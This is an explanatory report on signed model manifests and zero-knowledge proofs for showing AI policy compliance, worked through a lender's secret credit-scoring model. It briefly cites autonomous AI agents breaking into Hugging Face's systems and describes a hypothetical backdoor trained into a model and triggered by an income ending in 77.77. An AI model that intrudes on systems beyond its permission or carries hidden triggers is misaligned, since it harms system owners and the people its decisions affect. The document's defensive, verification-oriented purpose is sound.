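# Signed model manifests and zero-knowledge proofs of AI policy compliance

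## What has to be shown, to whom, and with which tools

Signed model manifests and zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic tools that let an AI provider give outsiders evidence about a model while keeping its inner workings secret. A manifest lists the files that make up a model, with a short digital fingerprint of each, and a signature on the list shows who vouches for it. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a precise statement about secret data is true without learning anything else about the data. Together, these tools could let a company show a regulator, auditor or customer that its model meets a stated policy without handing over the training data or the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its outputs).

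Demand for such tools arises because auditors ask for more access to models and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls the dispute unresolved. In a recent case it cites, autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions fixed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The companies' worry has some basis, since outsiders have extracted training data from models that they could only query over the internet.

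Outsiders without access mostly depend on the provider's word. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) notes that developers write their own performance reports, and that auditors who work from a developer's documents may see only a selection. Full disclosure has drawbacks too. According to *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026), US banks send examiners validation reports and sometimes the weights and customer data. The process takes months, and each additional reader could leak the material.

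### A lender and a postcode

Consider a lender that scores loan applications with a secret model. In its simplest form the model is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + w₃ × missed payments + w₄ × postcode value

The postcode value might be the average house price in the applicant's district, in thousands of euros. A policy requires the lender to give no weight to an applicant's postcode, which for this formula means w₄ = 0. The lender would rather not publish the other three weights, because competitors could copy them and applicants could tailor their answers to them. The supervisor wants more than the lender's assurance that w₄ = 0.

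A similar case arose in Finland in 2015, when the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused a loan to a man from a sparsely populated rural area who wanted to buy building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that his score was based on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, and that nobody had looked at his income. He would have received the loan had he been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year before taking the case to a tribunal, which prohibited the practice in March 2018. The data protection authority later ordered the company to explain the logic of its automated decisions to an applicant who had complained, according to *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a notice published by the European Data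 Protection Board (EDPB). The *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, relied on lenders' own answers and found that some had still never checked their scoring criteria against discrimination law.

Cryptographic evidence is worth the effort mainly where the verifier cannot assume that the provider answers honestly. If the lender uses a weighted sum and returns true scores, the supervisor could find w₄ by submitting two test applications that differ only in postcode. Similarly, in experiments by Goyal and colleagues on small classifiers, more queries and computing power helped auditors estimate the gap in outcomes between two groups more than a view of the model's internals did. But access to the internals was decisive when auditors had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response or a substitute.

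### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 hexadecimal digits beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 digits beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 value. A supervisor who holds the hash of the lender's weight file can therefore recognise the file later and detect a change to even a single digit.

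A Merkle tree extends this to many files. If the model has four files, the lender hashes each one, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together. Hashing those two values together gives the root, a single value that fixes all four files. To show that the third file belongs to the model, the lender supplies that file, the hash of the fourth and the joint hash of the first two, and the supervisor recomputes the root. For a model with a million files, the lender would need to supply only twenty hashes with the file.

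Neither device shows the supervisor who vouches for the files. The lender can show this with a digital signature, which it makes with a private key and which anyone can check with the matching public key. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the usual security goal, that someone who has seen many signed messages still cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. If the lender signs the sentence "the postcode weight is zero", the result is a signed claim. The supervisor can be sure that the lender made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true.

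A commitment fixes secret data without revealing it. It must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning that its maker cannot later open it to different contents. A bare hash can fail to hide. If the lender published the hash of w₄ alone, and the weight were a number between −10 and 10 with three decimals, a rival could hash all 20,001 candidates and see which one matched. The lender can prevent this by hashing the weights together with a long random number r. The rival cannot guess r, and the lender cannot find other weights and another r that give the same hash.

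Lawyers and computer scientists saw early on that this might help with oversight. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) lists loan approvals among the decisions that computers had taken over from people. In a talk of the same name, Kroll proposed that a decision-maker commit to its policy and then prove in zero knowledge that it had followed the policy, even if some or all of it stays secret.

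### What a zero-knowledge proof proves

Every such proof has a public part, the statement, and a secret part, the witness that makes the statement true. Scaramuzza and colleagues use the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. The threshold is public, the citizen's income is the witness, and the proof shows that the income is below the threshold without revealing the income. In the lender's case, the public part is the commitment c and the rule about postcodes, and the witness is the four weights and the random number r. The statement is that the lender knows weights and a number r that hash to c, and that w₄ = 0.

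The proof must show that the lender knows weights with w₄ = 0 that hash to c, not just that such weights exist. A hash function has far more possible inputs than hash values, so many inputs share each value. Some set of weights with w₄ = 0 therefore almost certainly hashes to c, whatever weights the lender really uses, although nobody could find it. A proof of mere existence would be worthless, so proof systems for auditing need knowledge soundness. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the requirement that if the verifier accepts, the prover must possess a valid witness.

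Balan and colleagues list three properties that make a protocol a zero-knowledge proof. Completeness means an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. Soundness means no prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with negligible probability. Zero-knowledge means the exchange reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

A protocol that the cryptographer Claus Schnorr presented in 1989 shows all three, and it is small enough to work through by hand. This example uses arithmetic modulo 23, which replaces every result with its remainder after division by 23. The prover wants to show that it knows a secret, x = 7. The public value is y = 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128.

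1. The prover picks a random number, say 5, and sends t = 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. The prover answers with s = 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so 26 shrinks to 4.
4. The verifier checks that 2ˢ equals t × y³. The left side is 2⁴ = 16, and the right side is 9 × 13³ = 19,773, which also leaves 16.

The check always succeeds for a prover who knows x. This property is called completeness. A prover who could answer two different challenges after sending the same t could subtract one answer from the other and calculate x. So someone who does not know x can prepare for at most one challenge and succeeds one time in eleven; with numbers of realistic size, the chance is negligible. Anyone can choose the challenge and the answer first and work backwards to a t that fits. The resulting record looks just like a real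 one, so the record of a real run with a randomly chosen challenge cannot contain anything useful about x, which is the zero-knowledge property.

Schnorr's protocol proves knowledge of one secret number without revealing it. A zkSNARK does the same for the secret inputs to a long computation, in a single short message that needs no reply. In Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016, that message is only three points on an elliptic curve. zkSNARKs have a weaker form of soundness, which holds only against provers with limited computing power and under stated mathematical assumptions, so cryptographers, strictly speaking, call such a proof an argument.

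The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the provider first commits to its training data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later ask their own questions, and the provider answers each with a proof about the same committed data.

### Whole numbers modulo a large prime

To prove a computation this way, someone must first write it as a circuit, a sequence of additions and multiplications. The numbers in the circuit are whole numbers modulo a large prime p, so they run from 0 to p − 1 and then wrap around to 0. Negative numbers are easy to represent, with p − 3 standing for −3, but decimals, which make up nearly all of a model's weights, are not.

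The usual solution is to scale and round. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.3724 becomes 372 and an income of 41.5 (thousand euros) becomes 41,500. Their product is 15,438,000, which stands for 15.438 because the two scales also multiply. The exact answer is 15.4546. Before the next multiplication, the circuit has to bring the scale back down by dividing and rounding. This is neither an addition nor a multiplication, so the circuit needs extra steps to show that the prover rounded correctly. The designer must also keep every number within range, since a value that passes p wraps around and gives a wrong result.

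Limits of this kind matter even for simple statistics. Uddin and colleagues wanted to prove statistics about a lending model on real US mortgage applications, but a circuit that simply added up the rows overflowed after a few thousand. They split 32,768 rows into 32 chunks and proved each chunk separately. The proved value for the model's calibration error (how far its predicted probabilities are from observed outcomes) was within 0.00037 of the value from ordinary arithmetic on the same rows.

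An error that small is harmless in an average, but it can matter for a rule that requires a weight of zero. At a scale of 1,000, a postcode weight of 0.0004 rounds to 0. In a district where the average house costs €800,000, the postcode value is 800, so the unrounded weight still moves the score by 0.32 points. The lender could truthfully prove that its rounded weight is zero while its unrounded model still uses the postcode. The supervisor must either require the lender to serve the rounded model or specify how small a weight counts as zero.

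### The assurance argument

Suppose now that the supervisor receives a compliance proof, a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model has w₄ = 0, and that the proof passes the check. To get from there to an accepted finding that the lender's decisions give no weight to postcodes, the supervisor needs six premises:

1. The manifest identifies the model.
2. The formal statement captures the policy.
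3. The proof system is sound.
4. The lender can prove the model's computation at bearable cost.
5. The model that the lender proved is the one it serves.
6. A body with authority accepts the result.

The conclusion depends on every premise, so strong evidence for one does not make up for weak evidence for another. If a lender's evidence for one premise fails, the lender may still be treating applicants properly, but the proof no longer gives anyone grounds to conclude that it is.

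A manifest doesn't fully identify the model if it lists the weight file but omits the program that prepares the inputs. That program could add a surcharge for certain districts to the figure for missed payments, and the postcode would then affect the decision even though w₄ is still zero. The proof would be correct but would cover only part of what decides the application.

A complete manifest does not help if the statement does not capture the policy's purpose. The lender could replace the postcode with the applicant's mother tongue, which in Finland varies by region. Whether that breaks the policy depends on what its drafters meant by "no weight", and no proof system can settle that. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) argues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often originates in society and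 not in the code. Statements about test results have a further weakness. Luck and colleagues show that a model can pass a proved test on a fixed dataset and do badly on fresh data of the same kind.

If the proof system is unsound, a lender with w₄ = 5 can produce a proof that passes every check, and the supervisor cannot tell it from a genuine one. This is a current concern. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that on 6 December 2026 the foundation behind the Ethereum blockchain warned that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system used by privacy applications such as Tornado Cash.

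Whether there is a proof to check depends on how much computation it takes to produce one. Showing that one committed weight is zero takes little, and Uddin and colleagues needed less than four seconds per chunk to prove a fairness statistic. Proofs about training take much more. In *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?*, Garg, Goel and colleagues report about an hour of proving for two to three seconds of training on a simple model with 250,000 records. If the lender replaced its weighted sum with one of the largest language models, proving each output would be orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

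Even a sound proof that takes little compute applies only to the committed model, and the lender may run another. The lender could prove w₄ = 0 on Monday and score Tuesday's applicants with last year's weights. Garg and colleagues contrast this with financial auditing, where everyone reads the same balance sheet that the auditor certified. An applicant never sees the certified model, only a decision that is supposed to have come from it. To rule out a substitution, the lender would also need something like a proof of inference, which shows that the committed model computed this particular decision.

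Whether a proof is accepted depends on law and institutions. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises a ruling that a credit scorer claiming trade secrecy against a customer must give the disputed information to a supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A lender in that position must hand over the information itself, so even a sound zero-knowledge proof would not meet the requirement.

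## Signed manifests: what a signature on a model establishes

Anyone checking a claim about a model must first know which model it concerns, and neither inspecting the weights nor reading the name establishes this. In a 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, the engineer Mihai Maruseac explained that nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious, and that users find out only when they run it. Several accounts on Hugging Face offer Meta's Llama models, and some belong to security researchers who want to show that a familiar name proves nothing. Maruseac also mentioned interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by tampering with the saved copy of the model from which training resumed.

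The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has developed a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format in June 2025, two months after the release of version 1.0 of a free software library that makes and checks the signatures. Maruseac leads OpenSSF's AI working group.

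### From files to a signature

Suppose the lender's model consists of three files: weights.bin, which holds the four weights; prepare.py, the program that prepares an applicant's data; and config.json, which holds settings. To sign the model, the lender runs the library on the folder. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes what happens next:

1. The library hashes every file, with SHA-256 or a similar function. It can hash very large files in pieces.
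2. It lists the path of each file beside its hash. This list is the manifest.
3. It wraps the manifest as an in-toto statement. In-toto is a standard format for statements about software. Each statement has a subject, which a hash identifies, and a predicate, which is what the signer asserts about the subject. Here a label marks the statement as a model signature.
4. The lender signs the statement, and the library puts statement and signature into one envelope.
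5. The library adds what a verifier will need, such as a public key or certificate, and saves everything as a file called model.sig beside the model. The format of this file is the Sigstore bundle, named after the open-source project that maintains the library. The signature is detached, meaning that the model's own files stay as they were.

The lender could instead sign the whole folder as one block, but then a user who needs a single file would have to download and check everything, which can mean tens of gigabytes. If the lender signed each file separately, someone could combine this year's weights with last year's prepare.py, and each file would still pass its check. A signed list prevents such combinations. Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite models this way and checked it successfully. The company then deleted config.json, and the next check failed.

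The signature covers only the files that the signer lists. The library skips files belonging to the version-control program Git, and a signer can exclude others. An example in Sigstore's *model_signing*, the library's documentation, leaves out the README file. Sigstore's *Releases* also mentions an option to ignore unsigned files during the check. If the supervisor used that option, and prepare.py read every file in its folder, someone could add a table of district surcharges to the folder and the model would still pass the check.

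A manifest can also reveal a small model's weights. OMS uses plain hashes, without the random number that makes a commitment hiding. This hardly matters for a model with billions of weights, because nobody can guess them all. But the lender's model has only four, and if the lender announces that the postcode weight is zero, a rival has three left to guess. Each has 20,001 possible values, so there are about eight trillion combinations. A computer testing ten billion a second would finish in less than 15 minutes. The lender can prevent this by storing a long random number in the weight file.

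### Fixed keys and keyless signing

The lender can sign with a fixed key pair, with or without a certificate (a signed document that ties a public key to a name). Since version 1.1, released in October 2025, the library has also let the lender keep the private key on a separate hardware device. In each case, the lender must guard the private key for as long as anyone trusts it, and every verifier must obtain the right public key.

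Sigstore recommends keyless signing, which avoids long-lived keys. The name is a little misleading, because the signer does use a key, but only briefly. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* outlines the process:

1. An employee of the lender, or its automated training system, logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate that ties a new public key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
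3. The library signs the manifest with the matching private key, which nobody needs afterwards.
4. A public log records the signature and the certificate, with the time. The log is append-only: new entries can go in, but nobody can change or remove old ones.
5. The library stores the certificate in the bundle, together with a proof that the log contains the entry. The log is a Merkle tree, so this proof is short.

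A verifier can still check the signature years later, because the log shows that the lender signed while the certificate was valid. But the verifier has to trust the identity provider, the certificate authority and the log's operator. Keyless signing also makes public who signed something and when. A lender that doesn't want to disclose this can run a private copy of the services, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains how to set one up.

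### What the verifier checks

A supervisor who receives the lender's folder and its model.sig has four things to check:

- The signature on the statement is valid for the public key in the bundle.
- The key belongs to the expected party. With a fixed key, the supervisor compares it with a key or certificate that it already trusts. With keyless signing, it checks that the certificate names the expected identity and identity provider, and that the log contains the entry.
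- The files in the folder have the hashes in the manifest, and no file is missing or extra.
- The model meets the supervisor's own rules. One such rule might ban file formats that can run hidden code when a program loads them.

The library performs the first three checks, but the supervisor has to specify whose signature to expect. The library has defaults for hashing and signing but not for the expected signer, since "there are no sensible defaults". A supervisor who accepted any valid signature would learn only that somebody had signed the files.

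Files can change between download and use, so the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends checking the signature both after download and immediately before loading the model into memory. The Coalition is an industry group whose sponsors include Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

### Who signs models

The largest adopter is the chip maker NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has since March 2025 signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, making NGC the first major model hub to do so. NVIDIA signs with its own fixed key, and users download the matching certificate from NVIDIA's website, so they depend on that website to link the key to the company. The catalogue's "Signed" badge also appears on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, where the signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, not that Meta made them.

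IBM signs its Granite models with keyless signing through its own identity provider, though IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental. Maruseac said in July 2026 that the upload software for Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing models and datasets, signs each model and that Kaggle's servers check the signature. He hoped that PyTorch and other frameworks for running models would in future refuse to load a model whose signature fails. Until then, users of those frameworks have to run the check themselves or trust the hub. Registries of ordinary software adopted Sigstore's signed statements a little earlier. Sigstore gives the dates as November 2024 for PyPI, the main registry for Python, and January 2025 for Maven Central, which serves Java.

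All of these organisations distribute the models they sign, so any user can hash the files and compare the results with the manifest. The lender's customers never receive the files, so the lender's manifest is useful mainly to a supervisor or auditor who can examine the model on the lender's premises, or who wants to hold the lender to one version.

### Claims about data, tests and licences

A manifest identifies a model, but a supervisor also wants to know other facts about it, such as how it did in a fairness test. *Signing ML Artifacts* divides signed claims into three kinds. An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, such as its training data. A property claim covers anything else, such as a benchmark score, and a claim about the model's licence would fit here too. Every claim ends with "as attested by identity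 A". The Coalition's board approved the paper in September 2025, and OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced it that November.

The Coalition bases this on the claimant model, a way of describing who relies on whom. Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model* illustrates it with a phone maker that claims an update is free of known weaknesses. The table compares that example with the lender's claim about postcodes.

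| Role | Phone update | Lender's claim that w₄ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant, who makes the claim | The phone maker | The lender |
| Believer, who acts on it | The app that installs the update | The supervisor |
| Verifier, who is able to check it | A security company | Someone who can read the weights |
| Arbiter, who deals with false claims | A regulator, the press, security companies | A tribunal |

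The phone example works because a security company can obtain the update and search it for malware. The lender keeps its weights secret, so no outsider can act as the verifier without trusting the lender to be honest. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for that trust while keeping the weights secret.

Without such a proof, anyone relying on a claim has to decide whom to trust. The Coalition wants consumers of models to choose which identities they trust and to lower that trust if a claim turns out to be false. A supervisor might accept a fairness score from an accredited laboratory but not from the lender, and the format allows this because outside parties can sign claims about someone else's model. But a signer loses trust only after someone discovers that a claim is false, which may never happen if the model is secret. The Coalition concedes that signing guarantees neither performance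 nor fairness, which is more accurate than its statement elsewhere in the paper that consumers can believe an attestation if its signature is valid.

The format for attaching claims is still unsettled. In June 2025, OMS reserved a place for them but did not yet support them. The GitHub user ralphbean, in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, argues for keeping each claim as a separate signed statement, because claims accumulate over a model's life. If the model's signature also covered the file that collects them, every new claim would invalidate that signature. But keeping claims separate lets someone delete one without affecting the model's signature. ralphbean answers that users can insist on the claims they need. That works for a test report the supervisor expects, but a lender could remove an auditor's unfavourable finding and the supervisor would never know it had existed.

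In July 2026 Maruseac described the opposite problem, which the podcast calls "attestation sprawl". Each file can currently hold only one claim, so a model that has been through many steps could come with dozens of files. The project is working on a single file for all claims and will not release version 2 of the format without it. The initial proposal puts each claim on its own line, and Maruseac acknowledged that someone could still delete a line.

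### Weights that unlock only on approved hardware

A model signature does not restrict where the model can run. This matters to a company that rents its model to a bank and has to install it on the bank's servers. In September 2026 OPAQUE, which runs AI workloads in hardware-protected environments, released a standard for this situation called the Weight Custody Manifest. Each manifest identifies the weights and sets conditions for decrypting them. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the service that releases the decryption key, both sign these conditions.

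The weights arrive at the bank encrypted. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* how the bank's server obtains the key. The server first asks the key service for a random, single-use challenge. Its chip then produces a hardware attestation, which is a signed report on the software the server is running. The report includes the challenge and a temporary public key. The key service compares the report with the agreed conditions and, if they match, encrypts the model's key so that only that server can read it. The builder can also link this manifest to an OMS signature, so that the weights the server unlocks are the ones the builder signed.

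OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration, however, runs in a single ordinary program, with synthetic evidence instead of a chip's report and a placeholder instead of a real key. In Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE's platform chief, Imran Siddique, describes running it twice. The program released the key when the reported software was on the approved list and refused when it was not. Siddique notes that this tests the decision rule, not the hardware. The same is true of the 91 public test cases, which skip the cryptographic checks on graphics chips.

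The standard protects a builder from its customer, whereas a supervisor worries that the builder or operator will misuse the model. The standard could still help a supervisor by documenting which weights and software the parties approved. But approval does not make software safe. Siddique points out that if the approved program has a function that exports the weights, it still has that function after the chip has verified it.

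### Unchanged, signed and true

When a signed model passes every check, the hashes support the claim that nobody has changed the files since they were signed, barring a weakness in the mathematics behind signatures. The claim that a known party signed them also depends on that party having kept control of its key or account. Beyond the party's own word, the signature provides no evidence that what the party says about the files is true.

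Suppose the lender replaces its weighted sum with a neural network, and a contractor trains a backdoor into it so that any application with an income ending in 77.77 gets a top score. The lender signs the network without noticing the backdoor. The signature check succeeds because the lender did sign the files and they haven't changed since. If the lender also signs a claim that the model has no hidden behaviour, that signature is valid too, although the claim is false.

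An earlier signature can catch some kinds of sabotage. The Coalition advises producers to sign as soon as training ends, because an insider could otherwise alter the model before its release. In this case the contractor planted the backdoor during training, so a model signed that early would already contain it. Signed records are more useful once someone has found the problem. If every model came with a signed record of its training data, another OpenSSF tool, GUAC, could list all the models trained on a tainted dataset.

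The check fails on a quantised copy even though nobody has done anything wrong. Quantising a model means storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. This changes the weight files, so their hashes no longer match the manifest. Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, has the same effect. A supervisor cannot tell from the mismatch whether it came from a careful conversion or sabotage. Whoever made the copy has to sign it again and add a claim that it derives from the original. Maruseac says version 2 should accommodate this kind of claim.

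Claims about the original model may not hold for its quantised copy, even if a signed manifest links the two. A fairness score measured on the original may be wrong for the copy. A claim can also be true only of the copy. For example, the weight on postcode might be zero only after rounding. Each claim therefore has to name the hash of the exact model it describes.

A thief who obtains the lender's private key can sign any model in the lender's name. The signature is valid and the files are unchanged since they were signed, but the lender did not sign them. Sigsum's *Claimant model* observes that only the publisher can tell whether a signature is its own. With a fixed key, the lender may not discover the theft for months, because nothing notifies it when someone else uses the key. It then has to tell every verifier. If the signatures carry no independent proof of when they were made, verifiers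 cannot tell which ones predate the theft, so they have to reject them all, and the lender has to sign its genuine models again.

Keyless signing reduces this danger because no long-lived key exists to steal. An attacker would have to take over the lender's account or its automated training system, and the public log would record each signature with its time. The lender could spot an entry it did not make, and verifiers could still trust entries from before the break-in. But the log does not stop the attacker from signing, and it helps only if the lender monitors it. In October 2025, Sigstore was still developing a tool for this. The Weight Custody Manifest has the same weakness in its chip's key. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from an attacker who has extracted the key, and researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips.

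The last case is a withdrawn version that returns to use. Suppose the lender withdraws last year's model because it used postcodes, and an engineer later restores it from a backup. The files are unchanged and the lender did sign them, so the check succeeds. It succeeds even if the certificate has expired, because Sigstore designed its signatures to remain checkable after expiry. Nobody can remove the entry from an append-only log, and revoking a fixed key would also invalidate every other model the lender had signed with it.

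To catch this, the supervisor needs current information as well as the old signature. Whoever keeps the register of approved models could publish a signed, dated list of their hashes every week and tell verifiers to reject any list more than a week old. Without the time limit, the engineer could restore last year's list along with last year's model. The Weight Custody Manifest does something similar for encrypted weights. The server must renew its permission at set intervals, and if the permission lapses, it must stop serving the model and erase the key. Siddique cautions that the public code alone cannot prove that a real server has erased anything.

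These measures work only if someone applies them before the model runs. In an internet draft on signing AI models, Sharif notes that Sigstore signs stored files and does not cover a model's outputs. The lender holds its own weights unencrypted, so it can load the withdrawn version without running any check.

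## Turning a policy into a statement that can be proved

A compliance proof lets a supervisor check a claim without taking the signer's word for it, but only if someone can write the claim as a circuit. Writing the circuit is often harder than making the proof, because a policy in ordinary language can usually be formalized in several ways, and the proof covers only the version in the circuit.

### What a compliance proof is

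The definition has two public parts and two secret ones. The public parts are a commitment c and a policy circuit P, which takes a model's weights and outputs 1 if they satisfy the policy and 0 if they don't. The secret parts are the weights W and the random number r that went into the commitment. A compliance proof is a zero-knowledge proof that the prover knows W and r such that

Commit(W, r) = c and P(W) = 1.

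For the lender's rule about postcodes, P only has to compare w₄ with 0.

The proof needs both conditions. Without the first, the lender could invent a model whose weights are all zero and prove that this model ignores postcodes. Without the second, the lender would prove only that it can open its own commitment. The supervisor also has to know exactly what P computes, because a proof labelled "no postcodes" is worthless if P compares w₃ with 0. Someone the supervisor trusts therefore has to read the circuit, or the program that generated it.

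The proof hides the weights but usually not the model's design. P takes a fixed number of weights in a fixed arrangement, so anyone who reads P learns how many layers a neural network has and how wide they are. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) suggests padding the network with dummy layers to hide its exact dimensions.

A proof of inference has a narrower scope. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form, in which the input and output are public, the weights are secret, and the proof shows that the committed model turns this input into this output. It does not show that the output was acceptable, so if the lender's model refuses someone because of a postcode, the lender can prove that inference as easily as any other. The survey also covers proofs of testing, which show that a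 model achieved a stated score on declared data. These are compliance proofs if the policy sets a minimum score. Proofs of training cover how the weights were produced.

| Evidence | What it covers | What the supervisor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed claim | Whatever the signer asserts | The signer's honesty and knowledge |
| Audit report | The auditor's findings, including matters of judgement | The auditor's competence, independence and access |
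| Compliance proof | P(W) = 1 for the committed weights | The proof system and the choice of P |
| Proof of inference | One output for one input | The proof system |

An auditor can report that the lender handles complaints badly, which no circuit could compute from the weights. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats proofs as evidence that auditors weigh when they decide whether a company complies. The auditor still has to decide whether P(W) = 1 amounts to compliance.

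### Facts about the weights

Depending on the policy, P has to examine the weights alone, the model's answers to a fixed list of inputs, or its behaviour on every input in some region. The postcode rule needs only the weights, but it has a consequence for every applicant, because if w₄ = 0 in a weighted sum, no postcode can change anyone's score.

In a neural network, the postcode value might feed 1,024 neurons in the first layer. P can then check that all 1,024 weights connecting the postcode to those neurons are zero, and the result again holds for every applicant. This check is stricter than necessary, because it would reject a network in which the effects of non-zero weights cancel out in later layers, even though the postcode could never affect the output. The lender can avoid the problem by training a network that has no postcode input.

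A model's weights can also be used to calculate an upper limit on how unfair it can be. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates this limit from the spectral norm of each layer's matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. Proving a limit for a model with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds. Few inputs are stretched to the maximum at every layer, so the limit can be much higher than the model's actual unfairness, and a fair model might fail the check.

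For most policies, nobody knows which weights to examine. Engineers can't identify the part of a language model that determines whether it will explain how to build a bomb, so they have to run the model and look at what it does.

### Scores on a fixed test set

For a proof of a test score, P contains the test inputs x₁ to x_N and the correct answers y₁ to y_N. It runs the model on each input, counts the wrong answers and outputs 1 if there are no more than the policy allows.

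*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave an early general demonstration. The provider makes a proof of inference for each test input, and every proof carries the same hash of the weights. The provider can then publish all the proofs, so that anyone can calculate the score, or make a further proof that reveals only the total. Publishing all the proofs reveals the model's answers, which rivals could use to train a copy. But it also lets outsiders look for problems that the total doesn't show, such as a face-recognition system being much more accurate for white and male faces.

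The method worked on many kinds of model, from regressions to a small language model, but it was slow. Proving a single step of text generation by the language model, which had 250,000 parameters, took 2,781 seconds. Three hundred such proofs, made one after another, would have taken more than nine days.

A proved score still has the statistical limits of any other test score. Suppose a supervisor draws 300 applications independently and at random from those the lender receives, and the lender proves that its model makes no forbidden decisions on them. If the model's true failure rate is p, it passes this test with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% for p = 1%. A model with a failure rate above 1% would therefore pass less than 5% of the time, so the supervisor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%.

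The proof guarantees that the 300 results are genuine, but it can't lower the 1% bound. A lender with 100,000 applications a year could pass all 300 tests and still make almost 1,000 forbidden decisions a year. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

The bound also applies only to applications that come from the same source as the tests. If the supervisor drew all 300 from Helsinki, it would learn little about applicants in Lapland. If the 300 were near-copies of one application, it would learn little more than it would from a single test.

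### Every input in a region

Some policies allow no failures within a region of inputs. The usual example is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input not change the model's answer. Zhong and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicts a patient's risk from reported symptoms, where a typo or a synonym should not change the prediction. For numerical inputs, the statement to prove is that the model gives the same answer for every input x in which each number differs from the original by at most ε.

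Testing cannot establish that a property holds for every input in a region, because there are too many inputs to check. A 784-pixel image has about 10³⁷⁴ variants even if each pixel can take only three values. The prover instead needs a certificate, which is a calculation that covers the whole region at once. The zero-knowledge proof then shows that the prover did this calculation correctly with the committed weights.

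*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar people alike. Under its definition, a model is ε-fair for an applicant if the decision stays the same when sensitive features, such as gender, take any value and the other features move by a distance of at most ε.

For a weighted sum, ε is easy to calculate. Suppose the lender approves applicants for whom

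3 × income − 4 × debt + w₄ × postcode

exceeds a threshold. Income and debt are on a standard scale, and the postcode code is −1, 0 or 1. An applicant from a district with code 0 clears the threshold by 2. The distance to the threshold is this margin divided by √(3² + 4²) = 5. If w₄ = 0, then ε is 2/5 = 0.4. If w₄ = 1, the same person in a district with code −1 would clear the threshold by only 1, so ε falls to 0.2. If w₄ = 3, the lender would refuse that person, and no positive ε is possible.

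With w₄ = 1, the applicant gets a certificate even though the model uses postcodes, because the effect is too small to change this decision. Conversely, someone who clears the threshold by 0.05 gets an ε of only 0.01 even if w₄ = 0, so a low ε may just mean that the applicant is a borderline case. "No weight on postcodes" and "individually fair" are therefore different policies, and a supervisor who wants one should not accept a proof of the other.

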